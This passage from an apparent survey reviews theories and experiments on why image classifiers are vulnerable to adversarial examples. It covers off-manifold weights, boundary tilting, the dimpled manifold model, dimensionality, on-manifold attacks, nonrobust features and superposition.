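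Let $d$ be the ambient dimension and $\ell$ the number of directions at right angles to the data subspace. With a standard initialisation, every coordinate of $w_i$ starts as a normal random number with variance $1/d$. The orthogonal part of $w_i$ then has a squared length of about $\ell/d$, and training leaves it there. The input gradient at an image $x_0$ is the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the active neurons. The analysis fixes each $u_i$ at $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. If $k$ neurons are active, the orthogonal part of the gradient is a sum of $k$ independent random vectors, and its squared length is about $k\ell/(md)$. Theorem 4.1 turns this estimate into a guarantee. For any $x_0$ in the subspace, with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the starting weights,

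$$\big\|\Pi_\perp\nabla_xN(x_0)\big\|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $\Pi_\perp$ keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to the subspace.

If half the neurons are active and 90% of directions lead off the subspace, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.9/2}$, or about 0.47. Suppose the input has 3,072 coordinates of size about 1, so its length is about 55, and the network's score for it is 3. If the slope stayed at 0.47, an off-manifold change of length 6.3, about 11% of the input's length, would bring the score to zero.

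The slope may not stay the same, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Theorem 5.1 therefore constructs a perturbation directly. Add up the orthogonal parts of the weight vectors of all neurons with negative output weights, and subtract those of all neurons with positive output weights. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of this sum with any one neuron's weights comes mostly from that neuron's own term. Moving along the sum therefore raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive one, which lowers the score. Moving the opposite way raises it. The direction does not depend on the image, so it is a *universal* perturbation: only the distance and the sign vary. That distance is at most

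$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current answer.

This bound matters mainly for inputs with very many coordinates. As $d$ grows, the length of the input grows like $\sqrt d$, while the bound depends on $d$ only through the score and the fraction $d/\ell$. At 3,072 coordinates, with a quarter of the neurons active and opposed to the answer, the bound is about 48 times the score. For a score of 3, the bound exceeds the length of the input. The theorem also requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons at this input size. Melamed and colleagues consider this condition a limitation of their proof technique, and real perturbations may be much smaller than the bound.

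The mechanism suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights. If their initial standard deviation is $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the orthogonal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Setting $\beta$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ lowers this bound to at most $1/\sqrt d$, about 0.018 for 3,072 coordinates. The other remedy is $L_2$ regularisation, which adds $\tfrac12\lambda\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$ to the loss. Each training step then multiplies the orthogonal part of every weight vector by $1-\eta\lambda$. Fitting the data doesn't change this part, so it shrinks exponentially.

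Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks trained on either random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space or MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made off-subspace and unrestricted attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. This is good evidence for the mechanism on data that lie exactly in a linear subspace.

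### The dispute over convergence

Haldar and colleagues object that these leftover weights lose their influence if training runs long enough. Under the logistic loss, the weights of a two-layer network that fits its training data keep growing, and their direction converges to a solution in which every weight vector is a weighted sum of training images and so lies in the data subspace. The leftover part doesn't shrink, but it becomes negligible beside the growing on-manifold part. In the linear example above, raising the on-manifold length from 1 to 10 with $w_{\text{off}}$ fixed at 1 would reduce the off-manifold share from 50% to 1%.

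In practice, however, training is finite. The gradient of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the score rises, so growth nearly stops while the scores are still moderate. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting values can matter in practice, but deny that they are the main cause of off-manifold attacks.

Another reason for doubt is that perturbations computed on one network often fool another with a different random start. In the flat case, the leftover weights of two independently initialised networks are unrelated, so a perturbation that exploits one network's leftover weights should have little effect on the other. Attacks presumably transfer because of something the networks share, such as the training data.

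The alternative that Haldar and colleagues propose does come from the data. They assume several clusters of images, each belonging to one class. Within a cluster, images vary only along the $r$ dimensions of a common flat subspace, apart from noise. But a small random offset shifts each whole cluster, mostly in off-manifold directions because those are the most numerous. An image in cluster $q$ has the form

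$$x=Ms+\zeta^{(q)}+\omega,$$

where $\zeta^{(q)}$ is the cluster's offset and $\omega$ is noise. Since the converged weight vectors are weighted sums of such images, their off-manifold parts are weighted sums of offsets and noise. The signal $Ms$ has no off-manifold part and drops out.

For unaltered images from one cluster, the off-manifold weights add nearly the same amount to a neuron's input, as a bias term would. Unlike a true bias, this amount depends on the pixels, so an attacker can change it. Haldar and colleagues call such weights "volatile biases". Their off-manifold attack moves an image against the offsets of clusters in its own class and towards those of clusters in the other class.

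These weights carry no information about variation within a cluster, but the offsets help to identify the cluster and hence the class. The network has therefore learned a real feature of the data, but one that is very easy to alter. The attack also counts as off-manifold only if we define the manifold by variation within clusters, because the line from one cluster to another runs partly along the offsets.

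### Results for the two norms

For these data, Haldar and colleagues bound the perturbations that fool a fully converged two-layer network. Let $\ell=d-r$ again be the number of off-manifold directions, here called the dimension gap. Let $K$ be the number of clusters, $c$ the share of clusters belonging to the rarer class, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of each coordinate of an offset. With high probability, there are successful perturbations $z_{\text{off}}$ and $z_{\text{on}}$ whose sizes are at most a constant times

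$$\|z_{\text{off}}\|_\infty:\ \frac{r\sqrt{2\log(2\ell)}}{c\,\ell\,\tau},\qquad
\|z_{\text{off}}\|_2:\ \frac{r}{c\sqrt{K\ell\tau^2}},\qquad
\|z_{\text{on}}\|_2:\ \sqrt{\frac{r}{c^2K(2+\tau^2)}}.$$

The assumptions allow $\tau^2$ to be at most of order $r/d$. At that value, the $L_\infty$ size of the off-manifold perturbation shrinks to zero as the gap grows, falling about eightfold as $\ell$ goes from 3,000 to 300,000. The bound on the on-manifold perturbation's $L_\infty$ size stays roughly constant. In $L_2$, the sizes of both perturbations approach constants, and the on-manifold one is comparable or slightly smaller.

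The $L_2$ result counts against the claim that the shortest route leads off the manifold, since the on-manifold route may be just as short under this norm. But an unrestricted attack can combine on-manifold and off-manifold movement. In simulations with an intrinsic dimension of 100, the on-manifold share of unrestricted $L_2$ attacks fell as the ambient dimension rose.

The contrast in $L_\infty$ may also be weaker than the bounds suggest. The proof bounds the on-manifold perturbation by allowing its whole length to fall on a single coordinate. When the simulation used random on-manifold directions, which spread a change over all the coordinates, the $L_\infty$ size of the on-manifold attack shrank towards zero too. An on-manifold change such as a change of lighting also spreads over many pixels.

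Haldar and colleagues also repeated the simulation with each of Melamed and colleagues' remedies. Starting weights 100 times smaller made the networks only slightly more robust, as did $L_2$ regularisation with $\lambda=0.1$. With this regularisation and the main simulation's learning rate of 0.1, 500 training steps would shrink any leftover weight to under 1% of its starting value. Leftover random weights therefore can't explain the vulnerability in these simulations. But the simulated data contained cluster offsets by design, so the result doesn't show how much offsets contribute in real images.

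### Boundary tilting

Both proofs rely on an idealised low-dimensional set, but real images vary a little in most off-manifold directions. An earlier paper, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), uses this variation to explain adversarial examples. It shows that a flat decision boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance while changing almost no predictions.

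Suppose the data are normally distributed in two directions, with a variance of 1 in the first and one millionth in the second. A linear classifier's weight vector initially points 9° away from the high-variance direction. Rotating it to 81° from that direction brings the decision boundary about 6.3 times closer to a typical image but changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data. If the second variance is exactly zero, the rotation changes no predictions. On such data, for any linear classifier there is therefore another that performs equally or nearly as well and is arbitrarily vulnerable.

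This only proves that vulnerable classifiers exist. Tanay and Griffin attribute training's tendency to find them to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines, which look for the flat boundary with the widest margin, to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. With strong regularisation, the weight vector pointed about 4° away from the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83° because the classifier used low-variance directions to fit the last few difficult training examples, and error on new digits went up.

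The support vector machine's weights never had a component along directions in which the training digits did not vary at all, because such directions can't help fit the data and the machine has no random starting weights for training to leave unchanged. Premise 3 therefore fails here for completely unconstrained directions, and the vulnerability comes from directions that the data constrain weakly.

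Rescaling the data can make the problem extreme. Before training, Tanay and Griffin also stretched the digits so that every direction had equal variance. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the stretching magnified it. The classifier got only 1.5% of new digits wrong, but a change of length around $10^{-18}$ was enough to make it misclassify a digit.

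Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. This part of their case is weaker because the tilted boundaries for 3s and 7s came with worse accuracy on new digits, whereas deep networks can be highly accurate on new images and still fail under attack. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea with a conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep the gradient closer to the manifold.

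### The dimpled manifold model

A network's boundary can also bend. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that the boundary comes to lie along the whole data manifold, with shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. The manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet scattered with images of cats and guacamole, with everything above the network's boundary labeled "cat". Training pushes the boundary down at misclassified cats where it starts above the sheet, and up at misclassified guacamole where it starts below, so the boundary moves closer to the sheet in both cases. In a second, slower phase, it bends to pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole.

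An attacker then needs only a short vertical step to cross the boundary. This explains why adversarial perturbations are tiny and look like noise instead of the target class. The depth of a dimple is roughly the image's score divided by the slope of the score in the vertical direction. With a slope of 10, for example, the boundary needs to be only 0.1 below a cat image for the image to score 1. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop steep vertical slopes because a gently bending boundary is easier to learn.

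The later proof by Melamed and colleagues supports the picture but not this reason for it. When the data lie on an exactly flat subspace, training can't change the off-manifold part of the first-layer weights, even if a steeper slope would help, so the steep slope is already present at initialization.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in two-layer networks trained on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. This distance dropped over the first few epochs (passes through the training set), then fluctuated without falling further. The model predicts this pattern, but so does any account in which the network quickly becomes more sensitive, because the average distance doesn't measure the boundary's direction. The distance was also small before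 training began.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and co-workers altered training images so that one network misclassified them, then trained a second network on only the altered images with the wrong labels. The second network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. They proposed that this happened because the perturbations contain real but fragile features of the target class.

The dimpled manifold model offers a geometric explanation. Suppose the first boundary passes a distance $\varepsilon$ below the cats and $\varepsilon$ above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by $2\varepsilon$ and relabels them "guacamole", and moves the guacamole up by $2\varepsilon$ and relabels it "cat". The second network's boundary must pass above the lowered cats, for instance by $\varepsilon$. That puts it $\varepsilon$ below the cats' original position, where the first boundary ran, so an unaltered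 cat lies above it and is labelled "cat". Shamir and colleagues say that the two explanations may be compatible, and off-manifold directions could be the geometric counterpart of fragile features. They consider the transfer of attacks between very different networks the main problem their model leaves open.

### Padding, resolution and the dimension gap

If the dimension gap causes vulnerability, widening it without adding information should make attacks easier. Haldar and colleagues did this by surrounding MNIST digits with a uniform grey border. A border three pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 but leaves the distance between any two digits unchanged. A network could ignore the border, and the attacker would then gain nothing.

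Wider borders made small convolutional networks easier to attack. As the borders widened, the $L_2$ change needed to bring accuracy down to a low level fell and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks fell too, and the same happened on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. However, the padded networks also had more parameters, because their first fully connected layer grew with the image.

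The second test used the ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, whose estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changes with resolution. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on them at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, all to about 99% accuracy, and attacked the networks with $L_\infty$ changes of up to 16/255. The networks' vulnerability increased with resolution.

Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect in a linear classifier. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, multiplying the dimension by about 50. The $L_2$ change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel stayed at 0.16, and the error rate on unaltered digits stayed at 2.7%. A larger gap doesn't harm a classifier that doesn't use the additional directions, but the deep networks in the later tests evidently did use them.

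The largest study of the question is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). It covers 192 trained networks: four architectures, each undefended or with one of three defences, at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side, on three datasets. The datasets contain vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures, which the network must match to their generators. The smaller images are shrunken copies of the larger ones, so the content is the same at every resolution. The researchers measured the mean squared change per colour value needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of correctly classified images.

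For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change per colour value fell by a factor of about 6 on food, 15 on seeds and over 20 on generated pictures as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The total $L_2$ length of a perturbation is the square root of the product of this mean and the number of colour values, which grew 39-fold. The seed perturbations therefore grew in length, from about 2.9 to 4.6, but the images' $L_2$ length grew about sixfold, so the perturbations shrank relative to the images.

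High dimension could also make networks vulnerable without off-manifold directions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points on concentric spheres. For any classifier on this dataset, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so the networks' vulnerability followed from their few errors on ordinary points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the spheres as having 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction led off the sphere at each point.

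Later theorems extend this reasoning to other data if each class spreads smoothly through the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes do so by estimating the volume of a box around each class. For the seeds, the average class occupied a fraction of about $e^{-0.80n}$ of the unit cube's volume at 32 pixels a side and $e^{-2.91n}$ at 96, where $n$ is the number of colour values. Classes this compact violate the theorems' assumptions and make the bounds uninformative. The estimate is rough because it needed at least 30,000 images per class, which the researchers made by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. They leave open whether geometry, the structure of image data or the design of the networks causes the trend. They varied the ambient dimension but didn't measure whether the attacks lead off the manifold.

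### Curved manifolds and deep networks

The proofs for two-layer networks don't carry over directly to the networks used in practice. Melamed and colleagues assume that all the data lie in one flat subspace. They report that 98 directions capture 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 capture 95%, so a flat subspace is a fair approximation, but the remaining 5% still produces weight updates in the other directions. The on-manifold directions also vary from point to point on a curved manifold, so a direction that is off-manifold at one image may be on-manifold at another, and training on the second image changes the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues describe the curved case as an open problem.

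Part of the argument also applies to deeper networks whose first layer is fully connected. Each first-layer update is still a multiple of the training image, so under plain gradient descent the weight components orthogonal to the data subspace keep their starting values. But the lower bound on the gradient doesn't follow, because later layers could amplify or cancel the signals from those components. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate's update separately, can also move the weights in directions outside the data subspace.

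Convolutional networks match the proof's setting even less closely. A typical first-layer filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, and patches of real photographs vary in all 27 directions. Training can therefore change every weight in the filter. Convolutional networks are still easy to attack, so first-layer weights frozen at their starting values can't be the whole explanation.

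The theorem by Haldar and colleagues doesn't depend on starting values, but it covers only two-layer networks trained to full convergence on flat clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. It also requires the number of clusters to be less than about a tenth of the number of intrinsic dimensions, so data with 30 intrinsic dimensions could have at most three clusters. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each probably contains several clusters.

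## Whether adversarial examples in fact leave the manifold

The proofs for two-layer networks explain how off-manifold sensitivity could arise, but they don't show whether attacks on a trained image classifier leave the manifold. Testing this requires comparing an adversarial image with the closest point on the data manifold, and nobody knows exactly where the manifold of real photographs lies. Researchers have used four substitutes for it, each of which introduces its own error.

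### Locating an unknown manifold

One way to test whether adversarial examples leave the manifold is to draw the images with a program. The manifold is then the set of images that the program can produce, and an optimiser can search the program's settings for the image closest to the adversarial one. The results may not hold for photographs, which are much more complex. The search can also miss the closest image, which makes the measured distance to the manifold too large.

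For real images, the flat subspace through an image's nearest neighbours can serve as a local approximation of the manifold. Fifty neighbours generally span 50 dimensions even if the manifold's intrinsic dimension is 13, so some off-manifold movement counts as on-manifold. If the neighbours are far apart, the subspace also cuts across the manifold's curves.

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions for a whole dataset and orders them by how much the images vary along them. The leading directions are then used to approximate the manifold. This approximation is flat even though the manifold is curved, and the cut-off between leading and trailing directions is arbitrary. A direction's variance is also an imperfect sign of its relevance to classification. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) gives an example in which two classes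 differ by 2 units in one coordinate, while every other coordinate is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The only direction that separates the classes has the lowest variance, so it would count as off-manifold under this method.

The last substitute is a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Its outputs approximate the manifold, but it may produce images that no camera would record and miss some ordinary ones. An attack that alters only the latent code can therefore produce an image off the true manifold.

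### Where unrestricted attacks go

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran the most direct test. They built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter at random and drew it at 28 by 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, the possible images form a manifold with six dimensions, two each for position and shear and one each for size and rotation. They attacked small convolutional networks with PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. For each adversarial image, they searched these six dimensions for the closest image on the manifold, keeping the letter and typeface fixed.

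The closest image on the manifold was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold roughly equalled the length of the perturbation. The perturbation therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle. The result was the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits in MNIST's format, where the manifold was approximated by the subspace through 50 nearest neighbours. Some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so an attack that changes them has certainly left the manifold.

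Isotropic noise would also produce a right angle, so finding one is less informative than it sounds. With 784 coordinates and six on-manifold directions, the noise's distance from the manifold is 99.6% of its length, and for the 50-dimensional subspace it is 97%. An attack could have stayed closer to the manifold than noise does. In the flat linear model, half of the attack perturbation's squared length lies on the manifold whenever $w_{\text{on}}$ and $w_{\text{off}}$ are equally long. The experiment therefore shows that attacks don't favour on-manifold directions, but not that they leave the manifold more than noise does.

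The PGD attack also started from a random perturbation and stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, so each final perturbation probably contained some of the initial noise. But Stutz and colleagues got similar results with another attack that penalises $L_2$ length, and this penalty discourages noise that doesn't help change the prediction.

In theory, a loss that is constant along the manifold has an input gradient perpendicular to it, but a nearly constant loss is not enough to guarantee this. With two classes, the gradient of the logistic loss is a scalar multiple of the score's gradient. An image with a score of 10 has a loss of about 0.00005, and the loss stays close to zero all around it. The gradient there is very short, but in a linear model with weights $w$ it still points along $w$, which may lie partly along the manifold. A low training loss therefore doesn't determine the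 gradient's direction.

Mouton's principal-component study, which allows a sharper comparison with noise, covers twelve networks, three for each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, an augmented version of CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10. For 10,000 images per network, Mouton found a nearby point on the decision boundary and split the perturbation that reaches it into the principal components of the images. The leading components, which account for 70% of the variance in the images, contained less than about 1% of the perturbation. The trailing components, which account for the last 1% of the variance, contained 40 to 80%, mainly because there are so many of them. The components in between each contained more of the perturbation than any single leading or trailing component.

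Isotropic noise would be spread evenly over all the components, so the peak in the middle shows that attacks prefer some directions. Images vary slightly along these directions, rather than not at all. This fits Tanay and Griffin's account, in which boundaries tilt along directions of low variance, better than it fits the account based on leftover random weights.

Mouton calculated the 40 to 80% figure by adding up the absolute sizes of the components rather than their squares, which gives more weight to many small contributions. If 500 middle components each have size 3 and 2,500 trailing ones each have size 1, the trailing components make up 62.5% of the total by absolute size but only 36% of the squared length.

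Similar evidence exists for the embeddings of vision-language models, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, attacked CLIP and found that adversarial embeddings have more of their length in directions in which clean embeddings rarely extend. Ten principal components of the clean embeddings also reconstructed adversarial embeddings less accurately than clean ones. This doesn't show that the adversarial images left the image manifold, because an image could stay on it while its embedding moves somewhere unusual, and these attacks targeted the embedding itself.

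An attacker can also avoid much of this departure from the manifold. On captioned photographs, a detector that measured the distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings separated clean from adversarial inputs to CLIP with a score of 99.99, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. When the attack also tried to keep that distance small, the score fell to 67.82. The score does not measure how many of these adapted attacks still caused errors.

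### Attacks confined to the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. Let $\mathrm{dec}$ be the program or generative model that turns a latent code $z$ into an image. Their on-manifold attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big).$$

A perturbed image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label $y$ is still its most probable label under the true data distribution. To keep the label from changing, a separate generative model was trained for each class on the real datasets. On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones, and the changes had a visible meaning. On FONTS, the changes shifted and rotated the letter, while on other datasets they removed the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover.

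Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except on adversarially trained networks. They conclude that an on-manifold adversarial example is a generalisation error, since the image could have appeared in the test set. In support of this, training on such examples lowered the test error on FONTS, especially when training images were scarce.

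Ordinary attacks on the fully connected networks succeeded too often for any trend to show, with success rates near 100% at every training size. $L_2$ attacks succeeded less often, but their success rates also stayed roughly flat. On a dataset of faces, the average size of the perturbation, which is not capped at 100% as a success rate is, led to the same conclusion.

Mouton found a similar contrast in photographs, using eight groups of networks from a public benchmark. Within each group, Mouton ranked the networks by the average distance from training images to the decision boundary and compared this with their ranking by test accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.19 when the search for the boundary could go in any direction, and 0.66 when it was limited to the first three to eight principal components. Distance to the boundary along the main directions of variation therefore predicts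 accuracy on new images much better than the shortest distance does.

### Evidence for on-manifold vulnerability

The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are the clearest case in which adversarial examples stay on the manifold. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points to tell the spheres apart made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then ran an attack that returned to the sphere after every step, which kept it on the manifold. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

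This disproves the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold. It also qualifies the claim that on-manifold robustness is equivalent to generalisation, since a network can have an error rate too low to measure even when almost every point on the manifold is close to another on-manifold point that the network misclassifies.

The effect depends on the manifold having many dimensions. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

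$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.10 in 500 dimensions but 0.42 in 30. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors at all, although this doesn't prove that none existed. Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image datasets are well below 100, although some for handwritten digits are higher.

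Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether the argument applies to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay 6.59 away from a digit on average. A real convolutional network got fewer digits wrong, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. So the network's errors on ordinary digits don't explain why it was so easy to attack. The vulnerability must have another source, possibly off-manifold sensitivity.

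Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case from real images in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They report that approximately on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. One of their experiments compares PGD on pixels with PGD on the latent code of a generative model. The table gives the percentage of images that networks classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

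| Dataset and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |

Against ordinarily trained networks, the latent attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, and only by about 2 points. It was far stronger against the adversarially trained networks, but those had been trained against pixel attacks. The two attacks' size limits also aren't comparable. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the pixel attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the latent code by up to 0.1 in the code's own units. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a latent attack can change the image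 a lot, so it may succeed simply because its changes are larger.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by giving both attacks the same $L_2$ limit in pixels. They computed the principal components of each CIFAR-10 class and confined one attack to the first 500 and another to the last 500. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 92.14% on clean images to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second, so changes along the leading components did more damage. An unrestricted attack reduced accuracy to 5.27%.

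However, 500 directions are a very generous approximation of the manifold, since estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are far lower. Going by Melamed and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 as a whole, more than half of the first 500 components together probably account for less than 5% of the variance. The first 500 therefore include many of the low-variance directions that Mouton found contribute most to adversarial perturbations. The serious damage done by both attacks is also unsurprising, because by Fawzi and colleagues' formula, an attacker limited to 500 random directions out of 3,072 needs a perturbation only about 2.5 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one.

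The next table compares the designs of these experiments.

| Experiment | Stand-in for the manifold | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, ordinary attack | exact generator, or 50 neighbours | 0.3 per pixel |
| Stutz and colleagues, on-manifold attack | exact or learned generator | 0.3 per latent number |
| Gilmer and colleagues | exact spheres | none, but the search stops at the first error |
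| Xiao and colleagues, latent attack | learned generator | 1, 0.1 or 0.02 in latent units |
| Xiao and colleagues, component attack | 500 or more principal components | same $L_2$ limit for both attacks |

The findings are compatible because the experiments test different things. The ordinary attacks by Stutz and colleagues show where adversarial examples end up when the perturbation can go in any direction, while the other experiments show whether an attack can succeed when it is restricted to an approximate manifold. Networks can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack, and Stutz and colleagues themselves found on-manifold examples.

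Xiao and colleagues' theory supports the view that unrestricted attacks leave the manifold. They prove that if each class is normally distributed within a low-dimensional subspace, an unrestricted attack concentrates on the directions leading off it. This result follows partly from their assumptions, because the loss in their model measures how improbable a point is under the fitted distribution, which gives any point off the subspace a probability of zero. Their trained networks provide better evidence. On MNIST, a network trained on latent attacks classified 96.78% of images correctly under those attacks but only 2.11% under pixel attacks, and the network trained on pixel attacks showed the opposite pattern. One would expect this if the two attacks exploit mostly different directions.

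*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) showed that diffusion models can also generate realistic images that cause errors, without perturbing a photograph.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and co-workers explain their relabelling experiment by saying that adversarial perturbations contain real but fragile features. This explanation may look like a rival to the off-manifold account because it does not refer to a manifold.

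Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment on five medical datasets. They define a feature as any function of the image that correlates with a class. A feature is *robust* if it still correlates with the class under the worst small perturbation, and *nonrobust* if that perturbation makes it indicate another class. For every training image that a first network classified correctly, they picked a target class at random. They then changed each colour value by at most 4/255 so that the network predicted the target class, and relabelled the image as that class. Because the targets were random, the visible content of the images no longer predicted the labels, so a second network could learn only from the perturbations.

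When tested on unaltered images with their correct labels, the second network had a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. So the perturbations carry information about the real classes. Mouton and colleagues also found that networks trained to rely mainly on robust features did worse on unaltered images, with accuracy on the tissue slides falling from 88.55% to 76.08%. They attribute the loss to the missing fragile features, but adversarial training also makes the learning problem harder, so the difference may overstate how useful those features are.

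Whether this conflicts with the off-manifold account depends on what "off-manifold" means. A feature can predict the labels of ordinary images only if it varies between them. In the flat model, $w_{\text{off}}\cdot x$ is zero for every unaltered image, so the off-manifold weights can't contain a useful feature, and fragile features would have to lie on the manifold. But real images vary slightly in most directions, and even a very small variation can reveal the class, as the cluster offsets do in Haldar and colleagues' theory. The two explanations are therefore compatible if off-manifold directions are those with low variance. Mouton's earlier finding that attacks favour such directions is what one would expect if both are right, but nobody has shown that the fragile features and the low-variance directions are the same.

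### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible only if the features' directions are not all perpendicular. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features so that their effects on a target feature add up.

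Suppose 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. Activating each by 0.1, with signs chosen so that their effects add up, changes the target by 0.5. With random signs, the typical change is about 0.07. As in the input space, the advantage over random noise comes from the choice of signs.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Superposition can be measured exactly in these networks, and it increases as features become rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, also reduced superposition. This is good causal evidence, but only for small artificial networks.

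There is no known way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. For each of several ResNet-18 classifiers trained against attacks of different sizes, they trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust classifiers, which suggests that these classifiers have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis can think of no other change that would have this effect, but the activity of robust networks may be concentrated in fewer directions, which would also make it easier to reconstruct. Even if adversarial training does reduce superposition, it doesn't follow that superposition made the original network vulnerable.

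Superposition is compatible with the off-manifold account because it concerns directions inside the network, not in the input space. A perturbation that weakly activates many unrelated features is unlikely to resemble any natural variation in an image, so it would probably leave the manifold, though Gorton and Lewis did not measure this. Superposition may also explain the relabelling experiment because, in their view, the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that the network uses for genuine classification.

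### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues connect vulnerability to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They define the network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and change it to raise the probability of the class until it passes the threshold. They then calculate the participation ratio of many such samples,

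$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, this effective dimension is exactly $k$.

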